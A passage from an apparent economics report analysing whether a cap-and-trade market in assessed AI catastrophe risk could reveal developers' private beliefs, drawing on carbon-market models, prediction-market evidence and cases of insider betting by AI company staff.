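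Their model has two periods. The regulator sets the first cap before it has up-to-date information about costs and harms. Companies learn the new facts before they act, and they know the rule by which the regulator will use those facts to set the second cap. Since they can move permits between periods, they divide the total evenly. Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits in the first period, and new evidence then shows that 80 a period would have been best. It will issue 60 in the second period, to bring the total to 160. The companies expect this, so they use only 80 permits in the first period and save 20 for the second. Permit use is then at the best level in both periods, even though the regulator had the new evidence only when it set the second cap.

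Pizer and Prest get this result by assuming that companies are fully informed. They describe new facts as improvements in society's best estimate, which the government learns at about the same time as the companies but cannot act on as quickly. The price then reflects all available information, and nobody has private information. The sulphur episode fits this assumption, since the health evidence and the proposed rule were public. It is good evidence that an expected cap affects today's price, but it doesn't test whether one company's private knowledge would.

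They also allow for regulators who change the cap for political reasons. Because firms can bank permits, today's price reflects expected political changes, so it can move a long way without any news about harm. In their model, a tax is better than permits when the political changes vary more than the changes that new evidence justifies. They call the sulphur case an open question, because evidence caused a large movement and then politics and the courts caused an equally large one.

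### Lemoine's model of scattered information

The economist Derek Lemoine has modelled what happens when traders each hold a different and imperfect piece of information about harm. Lemoine (2026), in *The Informational Role of Emission Markets*, compares a tax on emissions with a cap whose permits traders can bank. Each unit of emissions does harm worth $d$, which nobody knows at the start. Everyone begins with the same estimate of $d$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Events then unfold in five steps:

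1. The regulator sets the tax or the cap for the first period.
2. Traders of $N$ types receive private signals. Type $i$ sees $s_i = d + \varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\nu^2$.
3. Companies choose how much to abate, traders buy or sell permits, and the market clears.
4. The regulator learns the true value of $d$.
5. The regulator sets the tax or the cap for the second period, and companies respond.

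The regulator wants the cost of cutting the last unit to equal $d$, the harm from that unit. Under a cap, it therefore sets the number of permits so that the expected price equals $\mu$ in the first period and the price equals $d$ in the second. A trader whose signal suggests that $d$ is high expects permits to become more expensive and buys them now. Traders are betting on what the regulator will do after learning the harm, so they do not need to care about the harm itself.

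Besides the informed traders, the market has noise traders, who buy or sell for reasons unconnected with $d$. Their net purchases are $\theta$, with variance $\Theta^2$. The cost of abatement is $\chi A + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa A^2$ for $A$ units, so the marginal cost rises by $\kappa$ with each unit. The price in the first period is then

$$p_1 = \mu + \frac{N\kappa}{D}\,(b+\beta)\Big[d-\mu+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \varepsilon_i\Big] + \frac{(1+r)\alpha V}{D}\,\frac{b+\beta}{b}\,\kappa\,\theta$$

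where $D = N\kappa + (1+r)\alpha V$ and $r$ is the interest rate. In models of this family, $\alpha$ normally stands for traders' aversion to risk and $V$ for the uncertainty about $d$ that remains after they have seen their signals and the price. The constants $b$ and $\beta$ are positive and add up to less than one. They are presumably the weights that traders give to their own signals and to what they infer from the price.

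The term $\mu$ is the regulator's target price, which equals the tax the regulator would have set. It reflects only information that was already public.

The middle term contains the private information. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the true harm and the original estimate, plus the average error in the traders' signals. These errors tend to cancel out when there are many types of trader. The bracket is multiplied by fractions below one, so the price moves only part of the way towards the truth.

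The last term is the effect of the noise traders. The factor $(b+\beta)/b$ is greater than one, so the market amplifies the effect of their purchases. This is probably because informed traders cannot tell whether others are buying on news or for other reasons, so they treat some of the noise as news and value permits more highly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the original estimate is $50 million a unit, the true harm is $100 million, and the signal errors average zero. Let $\kappa$ be $0.5 million, the slope of the combined marginal cost in the three-developer example, and let $N\kappa/D$ be 0.5, $b$ be 0.4 and $\beta$ be 0.2. The information term then adds 0.5 × 0.6 × $50 million, or $15 million. If noise traders buy 20 permits, the last term adds another $7.5 million, and the price is $72.5 million. An observer who knew every constant but attributed the whole rise to information would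 overestimate the harm at $125 million, while one who took the price itself as the harm would underestimate it at $72.5 million.

Lemoine then works out when a cap is better than a tax. Let $\Delta$ be the expected total cost to society under a cap minus the expected cost under a tax:

$$\Delta = -\frac{b+\beta}{D}N\sigma^2 + \frac{\kappa}{2}\Big(\frac{b+\beta}{D}\Big)^2\Big[\frac{((1+r)\alpha V)^2}{b^2}\Theta^2 + N^2\sigma^2 + N\nu^2\Big]$$

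The cap is better when $\Delta$ is negative. The negative part is the benefit of information, since companies under a cap abate more when the harm is greater. The positive part is the cost of volatility. Noise and signal errors make abatement vary at random, which raises its expected cost because each extra unit costs more than the one before.

A cap always does better than a tax when marginal abatement costs rise slowly enough, because volatility then adds little cost. A cap also does better, however steeply costs rise, if the harm is uncertain enough or the private signals are precise enough. A tax can do better only when costs rise steeply, and its advantage is then limited. These results reverse those of Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper, which began the comparison of taxes and caps. In his model, a tax always does better when every unit does the same harm, as Lemoine assumes.

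A market can be good for society by this measure and still be hard for an observer to read. When marginal costs rise slowly, traders' purchases cause a lot of extra abatement but hardly change the price, so a small error in the observer's estimate of costs would hide the information. The number of permits traders have banked would then be a better indicator than the price.

For AI permits, the closest equivalent of $d$ is the expected harm from one unit of assessed risk. If A's true risk is ten times its assessed risk, each permit it surrenders allows ten times the risk the regulator intended. In Lemoine's model, A's staff could profit from knowing this, because the regulator will learn it in the fourth step and tighten the cap.

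If the regulator never learns $d$, this incentive disappears. The regulator would aim for a price of $\mu$ in the second period too, so a permit bought today would be worth $\mu$ next year whatever the harm turned out to be. Traders would have no reason to act on their signals, and only the noise would move the price. If the regulator instead had a 10% chance of learning $d$, a trader who was certain that the harm was $100 million and not $50 million would expect a permit to be worth only $55 million next year, so the price would leave out at least nine tenths of what that trader knew.

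In that case, the price can reflect only a forecast of what the regulator will come to believe. Assessors can learn a good deal without a catastrophe, for instance from failed tests or from break-ins like the one at Medicare. The price could respond early to dangers likely to be discovered this way, but it would not reflect dangers that developers expect to keep hidden. If no catastrophe happened, that would not show how likely one had been.

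A regulator that could not observe the harm might try to infer it from the permit price and set the next cap accordingly. But traders would then be betting on how the regulator interpreted their trades. To draw out such information for climate change, *Informationally Efficient Climate Policy* (Lemoine, 2022) proposes a separate instrument called "carbon shares", a system of deposits and refunds meant to make markets estimate future damage.

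The model assumes that each type consists of many small traders and that none of them can move the price alone. These assumptions fit AI badly, because only a few companies train the most advanced AI systems. *The role of information and market concentration in regulation* (Karp, 2025) models a small number of strategic companies whose private signals about their own costs are correlated with the damage. AI developers may have such signals, because a developer that finds its AI system hard to control learns both that safety is expensive and that the danger is greater than it thought.

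The model also assumes that traders know something useful about harm. Lemoine calls for empirical work on how much private information about climate damage exists. AI developers probably know more about the danger of their products than power companies know about the climate, but the evidence so far covers incidents and test results, which fall well short of estimates of catastrophic risk.

### How well carbon prices absorb information

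Studies of the European carbon market suggest that private information reaches prices slowly. In *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets*, Borri, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier data to 2022 and again found that frequent traders' purchases predict later price changes. If the price had reflected what these companies knew as soon as they bought, their purchases would not have predicted later changes. In the study's model, trading takes time and money, so some companies with useful information never act on it.

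Outside investors can also make prices less informative. Chen (2024), in *Real Effects of Carbon Financialization*, distinguishes speculators, who research the supply of permits and the demand for them, from investors who buy permits to spread or offset other risks. Speculators bring information into the price, while the other investors add noise because they may sell when they need cash. To find out which kind was active, Chen measured how traders responded to gaps between the futures price and the current price of permits. When the gap widened by 1%, specialist carbon firms bought 4% more permits and investment banks bought 0.8% more, while commodity trading companies did not respond measurably. The traders who did most to correct the price seemed to have the least capital.

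In the days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European permit price fell from €95 to €55 a tonne. If anything, it should have risen, because expensive gas encourages power stations to burn coal, which emits more. Chen attributes the fall to investors selling permits to cover losses on gas. The price recovered to about €80 within roughly a week. The fall did not reflect news about the cost of cutting emissions or about climate policy.

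Chen also tested how well past price movements predicted later ones, which they should not do in a market that absorbs news immediately. The price had become less efficient by both of his measures in recent years, as more financial investors arrived. The link with investors is a correlation over a short period, and his account of the crash relies partly on what people in the industry said. The tests are also narrower than the word "informativeness" suggests, because a price can pass them by quickly absorbing public news about energy and policy, without reflecting anything a company privately knows about harm.

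He concludes that the carbon market has too little speculation. An AI permit market might have the same problem, since few outsiders could judge a developer's systems well enough to bet on a reassessment of their risk. Investors who bought permits as a general bet on AI would be easier to find, but their trades would depend on how well the industry was doing.

### The developer's own losses

A developer can also fear the catastrophe because of what it would lose itself, through lawsuits, criminal penalties or the destruction of its business. This affects the price without any banking, since the company runs the risk today. Let $\ell$ be the loss that the developer expects to bear for each unit of assessed risk it keeps. Cutting one more unit now saves the price of a permit and this expected loss as well, so the developer abates until

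$$C'(a) = P + \ell$$

The private belief enters through $\ell$. Suppose A would lose $1 trillion in the catastrophe. If it trusts the assessors, each unit carries a one-in-a-million chance of that loss, so the expected loss per unit is $1 million. If it privately believes its true risk is ten times the assessed figure, the expected loss per unit is $10 million.

In the one-year example with a cap of 100, the price is $49.5 million if A trusts the assessors. If A believes its risk is ten times higher, it cuts 55 units and surrenders 25 permits, and the price falls to $45 million. Greater private fear lowers the price here because a frightened developer makes its systems safer and needs fewer permits, whereas on the belief reading of permit prices it should raise the price. The expectation of a reassessment pushes the price up and the fear of loss pushes it down, so an observer cannot conclude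 from an unchanged price that nobody has become more worried.

The effect is probably small for most companies. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, however many people a catastrophe harms, and an irreversible takeover by AI might leave no court to hear a claim. The known legal exposure in 2026 came from far smaller events. After the Medicare break-in, an Australian task force began examining whether anyone had committed a crime, according to ITPro. Fear that they and their families might die would give executives a stronger motive than any court could, if they let it affect how many permits the company held. If that fear were worth $50 million a unit to all three developers in the example, they would make the required cuts without a permit price, and the permits would sell for nothing.

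## Why one price cannot separate costs from risk

Abatement costs, an expected reassessment and a developer's fear of its own losses can all move the permit price, and an observer would see only their combined effect. Carbon markets have a similar problem, because companies know more about their own emissions and costs than anyone else. Cantillon and Slechten (2018), in *Information Aggregation in Emissions Markets with Abatement*, worked out when a single permit price can combine everything that companies privately know.

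### The model

In the model, $N$ companies emit carbon over $T$ periods and surrender permits once, at the end. At the start of each period, a company privately learns how much it emitted in the previous period and receives a rough signal of how much it will emit in this one. It then trades permits and decides how much to abate. Halfway through each period, everyone learns the previous period's total emissions. After the last period, each company pays a fine of $K$ for every permit it lacks, and leftover permits become worthless. Abating $a$ units costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta a^2$, where $\theta$ differs between companies, so the marginal cost is $\theta a$.

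The other assumptions are as favourable to the market as possible. Trading costs nothing, there is one price, no company can move it alone, and companies care only about their expected costs. Each company also knows how the price depends on everyone's information and uses the price to update its own forecast. Economists call this a rational expectations equilibrium.

In a market for AI risk, the equivalent of emissions before abatement is unabated assessed risk, which is the assessed risk developers would have if they did nothing to reduce it. A developer's private signal would be its forecast of what the assessors will find.

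### The probability in the price

At the end of the model, nobody can abate any more. If the companies together have too few permits, a permit is worth the fine it saves, so the price is $K$. If they have enough, the price is zero. Let $Z$ be the number of permits they will lack, which is negative if there is a surplus. At any earlier time $t$, given the information $I_t$, the price is

$$p_t = K \times \Pr(Z > 0 \mid I_t)$$

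With a fine of $100 million, a price of $50 million therefore implies a 50% chance of a shortage.

The price still equals the marginal cost of abatement, because abatement changes the chance of a shortage. Suppose the fine is $100 million and the three developers from the earlier example expect a total unabated assessed risk of 200 units, with the actual total equally likely to be higher or lower. At a price of $50 million they abate 100 units, so they expect to need the 100 permits that exist. The chance of a shortage is then 50%, which makes a permit worth $50 million, the same as its price. If the price were $60 million, they would abate 120 units, a shortage would be less likely than not, and a permit would be worth less than $50 million, so the price would have to fall.

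The chance of a permit shortage has little to do with the chance of catastrophe. The 100 permits allow an assessed chance of catastrophe of one in 10,000 a year, while the chance of a shortage is one in two. The regulator can also change the chance of a shortage without changing anyone's view of the danger. If the forecast of 200 units follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, doubling the fine to $200 million would raise the price to about $56 million and lower the chance of a shortage to about 28%.

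Even the chance of a shortage is hard to calculate if the rules differ from those in the model. In *Market Design for the Environment* (2023), Cantillon and Slechten point out that a fine limits the price only if paying it replaces surrendering the permit. In the European market, companies must do both. If an AI developer had to pay a $100 million fine and then also buy a permit for about $50 million the following year, a permit would be worth $150 million in a shortage, and a price of $50 million would imply a one-in-three chance of a shortage. Banking complicates the calculation further, because a spare permit that stays valid has some value even when nobody expects a shortage this year.

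Companies could not carry surplus permits from the first phase of the European market into the second, and the price fell towards zero, as the formula predicts.

### When one price is enough

Cantillon and Slechten treat the uncertainty about $Z$ as approximately normal, which gives

$$p_t = K\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{-E(Z)}{\sqrt{V(Z)}}\right)\right]$$

Here $E(Z)$ is the expected shortage, $V(Z)$ is its variance, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The price reveals only the ratio of the expected shortage to its standard deviation. With a fine of $100 million, a price of about $31 million means that this ratio is −0.5. An expected surplus of 5 permits with a standard deviation of 10 gives this ratio, and so does an expected surplus of 10 with a standard deviation of 20.

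Cantillon and Slechten's Theorem 2 shows that the price can still combine all private information if companies' emissions are private but everyone knows their abatement costs. When emissions turn out higher than expected, the price rises and companies abate more. This dampens the shock by an amount that depends on abatement costs and on how close the market is to a shortage. Traders who know the costs can therefore work out the variance that goes with each expected shortage. Cantillon and Slechten prove that the ratio rises with the expected shortage, at least when there are enough companies, so each price corresponds to only one combination. Companies then trade and abate as if they had pooled all their information. The result also holds if nobody knows average emissions or the future business cycle in advance.

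The theorem implies that publishing past emissions should not move the price, because companies already knew their own emissions and traded on them. In late April 2006, however, several European governments announced their emissions for 2005, starting with the Netherlands and the Czech Republic, whose companies had emitted 7% and 15% less than their permits allowed. The price of a permit fell from €29.20 to €13.35 in four days (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006, *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*). Cantillon and Slechten take the market's reactions to such data as evidence that its price probably does not combine all private information. One possible reason is that companies with spare permits had not yet entered the market, which Cantillon (2021) lists among explanations for the high prices of 2005.

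An AI permit market that met all the conditions of Theorem 2 would combine developers' private forecasts of their assessed risk, but not their beliefs about dangers they expected the assessors to miss.

### When costs are private too

Theorem 5 drops the assumption that everyone knows abatement costs. Traders then cannot work out the variance that goes with an expected shortage, because they do not know how strongly other companies will respond to future shocks. The price may still reveal the ratio, but it cannot combine all private information, even when past emissions are public. Cantillon and Slechten omit the formal proof but explain which step of Theorem 2's proof fails.

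A low permit price can mean that emissions are lower than expected or that abatement is cheap. The difference matters to a company planning ahead, because cheap abatement will probably still be available next year, but a mild winter that reduced emissions may not happen again.

The theorem is about whether traders can forecast a shortage. Finding the cause of a price is harder. In the model's last period, traders have no later abatement to guess, so the variance does not depend on costs, and an observer can infer the expected shortage from the price even if costs are private. The observer still would not know whether a small expected shortage came from low emissions or a lot of abatement.

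Other factors also affect permit prices in real markets. Baudry et al. (2020) find that trading costs can raise or lower them. The 2023 survey by Cantillon and Slechten discusses short-sighted companies, overlapping climate policies, financial investors and fragmented trading as possible reasons why European permit prices are so volatile. In 2018 and 2019, these prices varied more, relative to their average, than the prices of oil, gas or base metals.

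### The same price from different causes

The three-developer example shows the observer's problem without any uncertainty. Its price is

$$P = m\,(R - Q)$$

where $R$ is the total unabated assessed risk of 200 units, $Q$ is the cap of 100, and $m$ is $0.5 million, the amount by which the combined marginal cost rises with each unit abated. The observer knows $Q$ but not $m$ or $R$. If the price falls from $50 million to $40 million, abatement costs may have fallen by 20%, so that $m$ is $0.4 million. Or $R$ may have fallen from 200 to 180. Costs could even have doubled, if $R$ had fallen to 140.

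With two years and banking, the price also depends on $g$, the average increase in its assessed risk that developer A privately expects next year. If each developer also expects to bear a loss of $\ell$ for every unit of risk it keeps, the price becomes

$$P = m\left(R - Q + \frac{g}{2}\right) - \ell$$

A rise from $50 million to $52.5 million could come from costs that are 5% higher, or from A's expectation of 10 more units.

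The argument that a price cannot separate these causes has four premises:

1. At any moment, the market gives an observer one price.
2. The price depends on several things that developers know better than outsiders do, including $m$, $R$, $g$ and $\ell$.
3. Different combinations of these produce the same price.
4. The observer has no other way to find out what they are.

If all four are true, the observer cannot tell from the price whether costs or beliefs about risk have changed.

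The general theory of prices gives some reason to question the third premise. Radner (1979), in *Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, showed that if traders' private information can take only a finite number of forms, a market will almost always have an equilibrium in which prices reveal all of it. Suppose $m$ can only be $0.4 million or $0.5 million and $R$ can only be 180 or 200, with no expected reassessment or private losses. The four combinations give prices of $32 million, $40 million, $40 million and $50 million, so a price of $40 million has two possible causes. But if the lower value of $R$ were 181, the prices would be $32.4 million, $40 million, $40.5 million and $50 million, and each would reveal both $m$ and $R$.

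This reply is weak because the observer would need to know the exact possible values in advance, and an error of $0.5 million would be enough to confuse two of the cases. Costs and risks can also take any value, not just two.

### What other data would add

The fourth premise is easier to challenge, because a regulator could collect data besides prices. Any of three changes would lower the price to $40 million: abatement costs fall by 20% for everyone, A's unabated assessed risk falls from 80 units to 60, or A's costs alone fall by a third.

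| | Everyone's costs fall by 20% | A's risk falls to 60 | A's costs fall by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Permits A surrenders | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Permits B and C each surrender | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Units A abates | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Permits A would want at $30 million | 42.5 | 30 | 35 |
| Permits A would want at $50 million | 17.5 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose the regulator gave A 30 free permits and B and C 35 each, the same numbers they surrendered before the change. If everyone's costs fell, nobody would need to trade. In both of the other cases, A would sell 10 permits, and B and C would buy 5 each. The quantities traded would therefore show that something had changed at A, but not whether it was A's risk or its costs. They also wouldn't cover developers that stayed out of the market. *Price formation in the EU carbon market* (Cantillon, 2016) used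 records of who traded with whom, when and at what price, and found that only some companies took part.

The regulator could learn more from individual bids. If A had to state how many permits it wanted at each price, the regulator could see how quickly its demand fell as the price rose, which would distinguish the last two columns of the table. But if cutting each unit of risk became $10 million more expensive for A, it would want 10 more permits at any price above $10 million, just as if its unabated risk had risen by 10 units. Only bids below $10 million would show the difference, and A might have no reason to submit any. Bids also would not separate a lower assessed risk from private fear. If A's risk were 80 units and it feared losing $5 million per unit, it would bid exactly as if its risk were 75 units and it feared nothing. All of these inferences require honest bids, which three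 large developers might not submit.

The assessors could settle that last case by testing A's systems with the safeguards switched off and publishing the result. If they found 80 units, the regulator would know that A was willing to cut 5 units for nothing. A might be afraid, but the cuts might also pay for themselves, for example by making a model more reliable for customers, and neither the tests nor the bids would show which was true. There would be nothing to test for models that a developer had decided not to train.

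Publishing only the assessed risk after abatement would help much less, because without banking the total equals the cap whatever caused the price. Carbon markets have had the same difficulty. European companies emitted about 4% less in 2005 than their permits allowed, and some commentators concluded that governments had issued too many. Ellerman and Buchner replied that companies might have cut emissions to sell permits or save them, and that comparing permits with emissions could not show which had happened. They had to estimate what emissions would have been without the market, using data on economic activity and trends in energy use and carbon intensity.

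Banked balances can distinguish a change in costs from an expected reassessment. If the price rose to $52.5 million because costs were 5% higher in both years, nobody would have a reason to bank permits. If it rose because A privately expected a reassessment, A would hold 5 spare permits at the end of the first year. But A would hold the same number if it expected the regulator to cut next year's cap by 10 permits on average. The balance would show that A expected permits to be scarcer next year, but not why.

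A second instrument could also help. If developers can bank permits freely, a contract for next year's permit should trade at the same price as a permit today, apart from interest, so it would add no information. If the regulator banned banking, the two prices could differ. Costs that were 5% higher in both years would raise both prices to $52.5 million. If A instead expected a reassessment, this year's price would stay at $50 million, while next year's permit would sell for between $50 million, the value B and C expect, and $55 million, the value A expects. However, the ban would stop developers from moving abatement between years.

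Another contract could pay $100 million if developers were more than 10 permits short at the end of the year. In the earlier example of a $31 million permit, this contract would be worth about $7 million if the expected surplus were 5 permits with a standard deviation of 10, and about $16 million if it were 10 permits with a standard deviation of 20. The two prices together would reveal both the expected surplus and its uncertainty. In Cantillon and Slechten's model, traders could probably then work out abatement costs too, because the uncertainty depends on those costs.

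Economic theory gives some support to adding prices in this way. Allen (1981) proved in *Generic Existence of Completely Revealing Equilibria for Economies with Uncertainty* that most economies of a certain kind have equilibria in which prices reveal all private information, provided that the information has few enough dimensions (roughly, fewer separate things to learn than there are prices). Jordan (1982) showed in *The generic existence of rational expectations equilibrium in the higher dimensional case* that prices can come arbitrarily close to revealing everything even when the information has more dimensions than the prices do. Both results concern equilibria in which traders understand exactly how prices depend on information, which is a demanding assumption for a new market with three developers.

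Both of these extra contracts would pay according to the supply of permits, unlike a contract that paid out if the catastrophe happened.

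## How prediction markets turn beliefs into prices, and where permits differ

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract on an AI catastrophe next year sells for 2 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% values the contract at 3 cents and expects to gain by buying it. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% expects to gain by taking the other side, which costs 98 cents and pays $1 if there is no catastrophe. The price settles where the two sides balance, and journalists then report 2 cents as a 2% chance.

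Reading a market price as a probability can mislead in two ways. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives the example of US presidential contracts that traded near 62 cents on the evening of the 2024 election. Reading this as a 62% chance makes sense only if contracts at that price pay out about 62% of the time, a property called calibration. The price may also differ from what traders believe on average, and this second problem matters more for inferring developers' private beliefs.

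### From beliefs to a price

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the price when traders disagree. His traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average winnings. None of them can move the price alone, and all have equal budgets, or at least budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Such a trader puts the whole budget on whichever side looks better, however small the advantage. At a price of $p$, a dollar buys $1/p$ contracts that pay if the event happens or $1/(1-p)$ contracts that pay if it doesn't. The two sides must hold equal numbers of contracts, which requires

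$$p = \Pr(q > p)$$

where $q$ is a trader's own probability for the event. At a price of 2 cents, then, 2% of traders think the event is more than 2% likely and 98% think it is less likely than that.

The price does not show how far above or below 2% these beliefs are. If the 98% are sure that the catastrophe cannot happen and the rest put its probability just above 2%, the mean belief is about 0.04%. If the 98% put its probability just below 2% and the rest are certain it will happen, the mean is about 3.96%. For a price of $p$, the mean lies between $p^2$ and $2p-p^2$.

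Manski calls prices near zero very informative because the range of possible mean beliefs is only about 4 percentage points wide at 2 cents, compared with 50 points at 50 cents. For a rare catastrophe, however, ratios matter more than percentage points. The risk allowed by the cap of 100 permits corresponds to a contract price of a hundredth of a cent, and at that price traders' mean belief could be as low as one in 100 million or nearly as high as one in 5,000. The upper limit is still useful to a regulator, since the mean belief cannot be more than twice the price.

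The Marginal Revolution blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a reply to an early draft of Manski's paper, objected that nobody had claimed the price was the mean belief, only that it predicted events well. This is a fair defence of prediction markets as forecasting tools, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know what the traders think.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gave a more encouraging answer by making the traders cautious. Their traders have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their wealth is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. A trader with wealth $y$ then buys

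$$x = y\,\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}$$

contracts. At a price of 2 cents, a trader with $1 million who believes the chance is 4% spends about $20,400, while one of Manski's traders would spend the whole million. Purchases are proportional to wealth and to the gap between belief and price, so the two sides balance when the price equals the mean belief, weighted by wealth.

The weighting matters when traders differ greatly in wealth. Suppose one developer has $800 billion and believes the chance of catastrophe is 1%, while two others have $100 billion each and believe it is 10%. The price would be 2.8 cents, although the simple average of their beliefs is 7%.

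Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe Manski's model as the worst case. In their simulations with other degrees of caution, the price was typically within a percentage point of the mean belief when beliefs covered a range of ten points. They also found market prices close to the forecasts that an average of 1,320 people per game had entered in an American football contest. But an error of one percentage point is 10,000 risk units, a hundred times the cap of 100. They also warn that prices are less reliable near $0 or $1 and when beliefs are widely spread. A contract on an AI catastrophe would probably have both problems. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan's *Makers and Takers* (2026) reports that He and Treich later proved that no other utility function in the same standard family makes the price equal the mean belief.

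The logarithmic result also assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract, which would not be true for developers. Suppose a developer with logarithmic utility thinks there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy 90% of its wealth. The developer would pay up to about 1 cent for the contract, ten times its own probability, because the contract pays when it needs money most. If the catastrophe would leave nothing to buy, the contract would be worthless to the developer, however likely it thought the event was.

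### Why informed traders might not trade

Even a trader who knows something valuable may find nobody to bet with. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, illustrate this with two people who consider betting a dollar at even odds on whether an event happens. A hidden report takes one of five forms:

| Report | Probability of this report and the event | Probability of this report and no event |
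|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The first person would bet on the event and learns only which of three groups contains the report: 1–2, 3–4, or 5. The second would bet against it and also learns only the group, but the groups are 1, 2–3, and 4–5. If the report is 3, each calculates a two-thirds chance of winning from their own information, so naive bettors would accept.

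More careful bettors would each ask what the other's acceptance implies. If the report is 1, the second person knows it and refuses. So if the first person has learned "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the report must be 2. The event is then unlikely, so the first person should refuse. By the same logic, the second person should refuse after learning "4 or 5". That leaves only report 3, where the bet is an even gamble, and anyone who dislikes risk declines it.

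Milgrom and Stokey prove a general version. They assume that traders dislike risk, agree about what any piece of evidence would imply, and have already traded until no gains from sharing risk remain. They also assume that everyone knows that everyone accepts the trade, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, private information never leads to a trade.

Milgrom and Stokey show that when markets reopen after traders have received private information, there is an equilibrium in which nobody trades but prices still change, and the change reveals all of that information. In their model, the change does not depend on traders' wealth, tastes and earlier opinions, as the price level does. Looking at price changes would therefore avoid the difficulty of interpreting a single permit price, but the result requires contracts on every relevant event, which permits alone would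 not provide.

The theorem does not explain how information gets into prices. In their conclusion, quoted in Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), Milgrom and Stokey ask, "Why do traders bother to gather information if they cannot profit from it?" In practice, informed traders seem able to profit because other people trade for worse reasons. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, an American exchange, and found that informed trading moved prices more in "single-name" markets, presumably those about one person or company, than in broad ones. Yet market makers, who post standing offers to trade, earned twice as much per contract in single-name markets. Bartlett attributes this to bettors who buy too many "yes" contracts on events that mostly do not happen. Their losses compensate market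 makers for what they lose to better-informed traders.

### How accurate real prices are

Prediction market prices are fairly good forecasts of ordinary events. Bürgi and colleagues collected 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, each with at least $1,000 of trading, and recorded their prices up to ten days before closing. More expensive contracts paid out more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. If that loss were the same across that range, a 5-cent contract would have paid out about 2% of the time. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

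Evidence from Polymarket, an exchange that lets people trade under pseudonyms, is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Their result for contracts below 10 cents depends on how they average:

| What counts equally | Average return | 95% interval | Payout rate minus price, in percentage points |
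|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | −0.23 |
| Every contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.24 |
| Every event, with its related contracts combined | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.20 |

The average errors in the last column would be tiny for an election forecast, but in risk units they are between 2,000 and 2,400, more than 20 times the cap of 100. An observer who doesn't know which way of averaging suits a catastrophe contract can't tell whether its price is too high or too low.

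Prices are less accurate long before a market closes. Le analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and estimated how far prices had to move toward or away from 50 cents to match actual outcomes. Kalshi prices needed almost no correction in the last hour before closing, but more than a month before, they were too close to 50 cents on average. Le's average slope alone implies that a 5-cent contract at that point corresponded to a chance of about 2%. Prices in large trades were no more accurate. In Kalshi's political markets they were even further off, but this pattern was not robust on Polymarket. Le left out every trade below 5 cents or above 95, so the study does not cover the prices at which a catastrophe contract would trade.

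One reason for errors at long horizons is that bets tie up money. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is one in 10,000, and the contract sells for 3 cents. The trader could buy the other side for 97 cents and almost certainly receive $1 a year later, a return of about 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4% and the exchange pays no interest, the trader has no reason to make the bet. The price could stay as high as 3.8 cents, nearly 400 times the trader's own probability, before betting against it earned more than the savings account. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers' losses on cheap contracts were no smaller in events where sellers needed less cash, so tied-up money can't be the whole explanation.

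Fees and price steps also make small risks harder to measure. According to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), Kalshi charges people who accept an offer 7% of $p(1-p)$, which is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and roughly 7% of the price of a very cheap one. A distortion of 7% would be tolerable. Kalshi's price steps are a bigger obstacle, because prices move in whole cents and cannot fall below 1 cent, or 10,000 risk units. Prices with that limit could not distinguish a risk at the cap from one a hundred times as large.

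Accuracy also seems to depend on how much money is at stake. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tests whether an investor who followed a forecasting model's probabilities would have made money on Kalshi. No model made a profit on the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. One model clearly beat the market on individual House districts, where the contracts were six days old and accounted for less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts. The House sample is small, and a single week of poor pricing could produce the same result.

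### Bets by AI company staff

Some evidence suggests that private information from AI companies reaches prediction markets. In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee after investigating the use of confidential information to bet on these markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which cites Wired. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Separately, Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts on events connected with OpenAI since March 2023. These included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser.

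Unusual Whales chose these accounts by features such as their age, trading history and size of investment, so some may belong to lucky outsiders. By June 2026, however, US authorities had charged a Google employee with insider trading over Polymarket bets that won more than $1 million, according to *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026).

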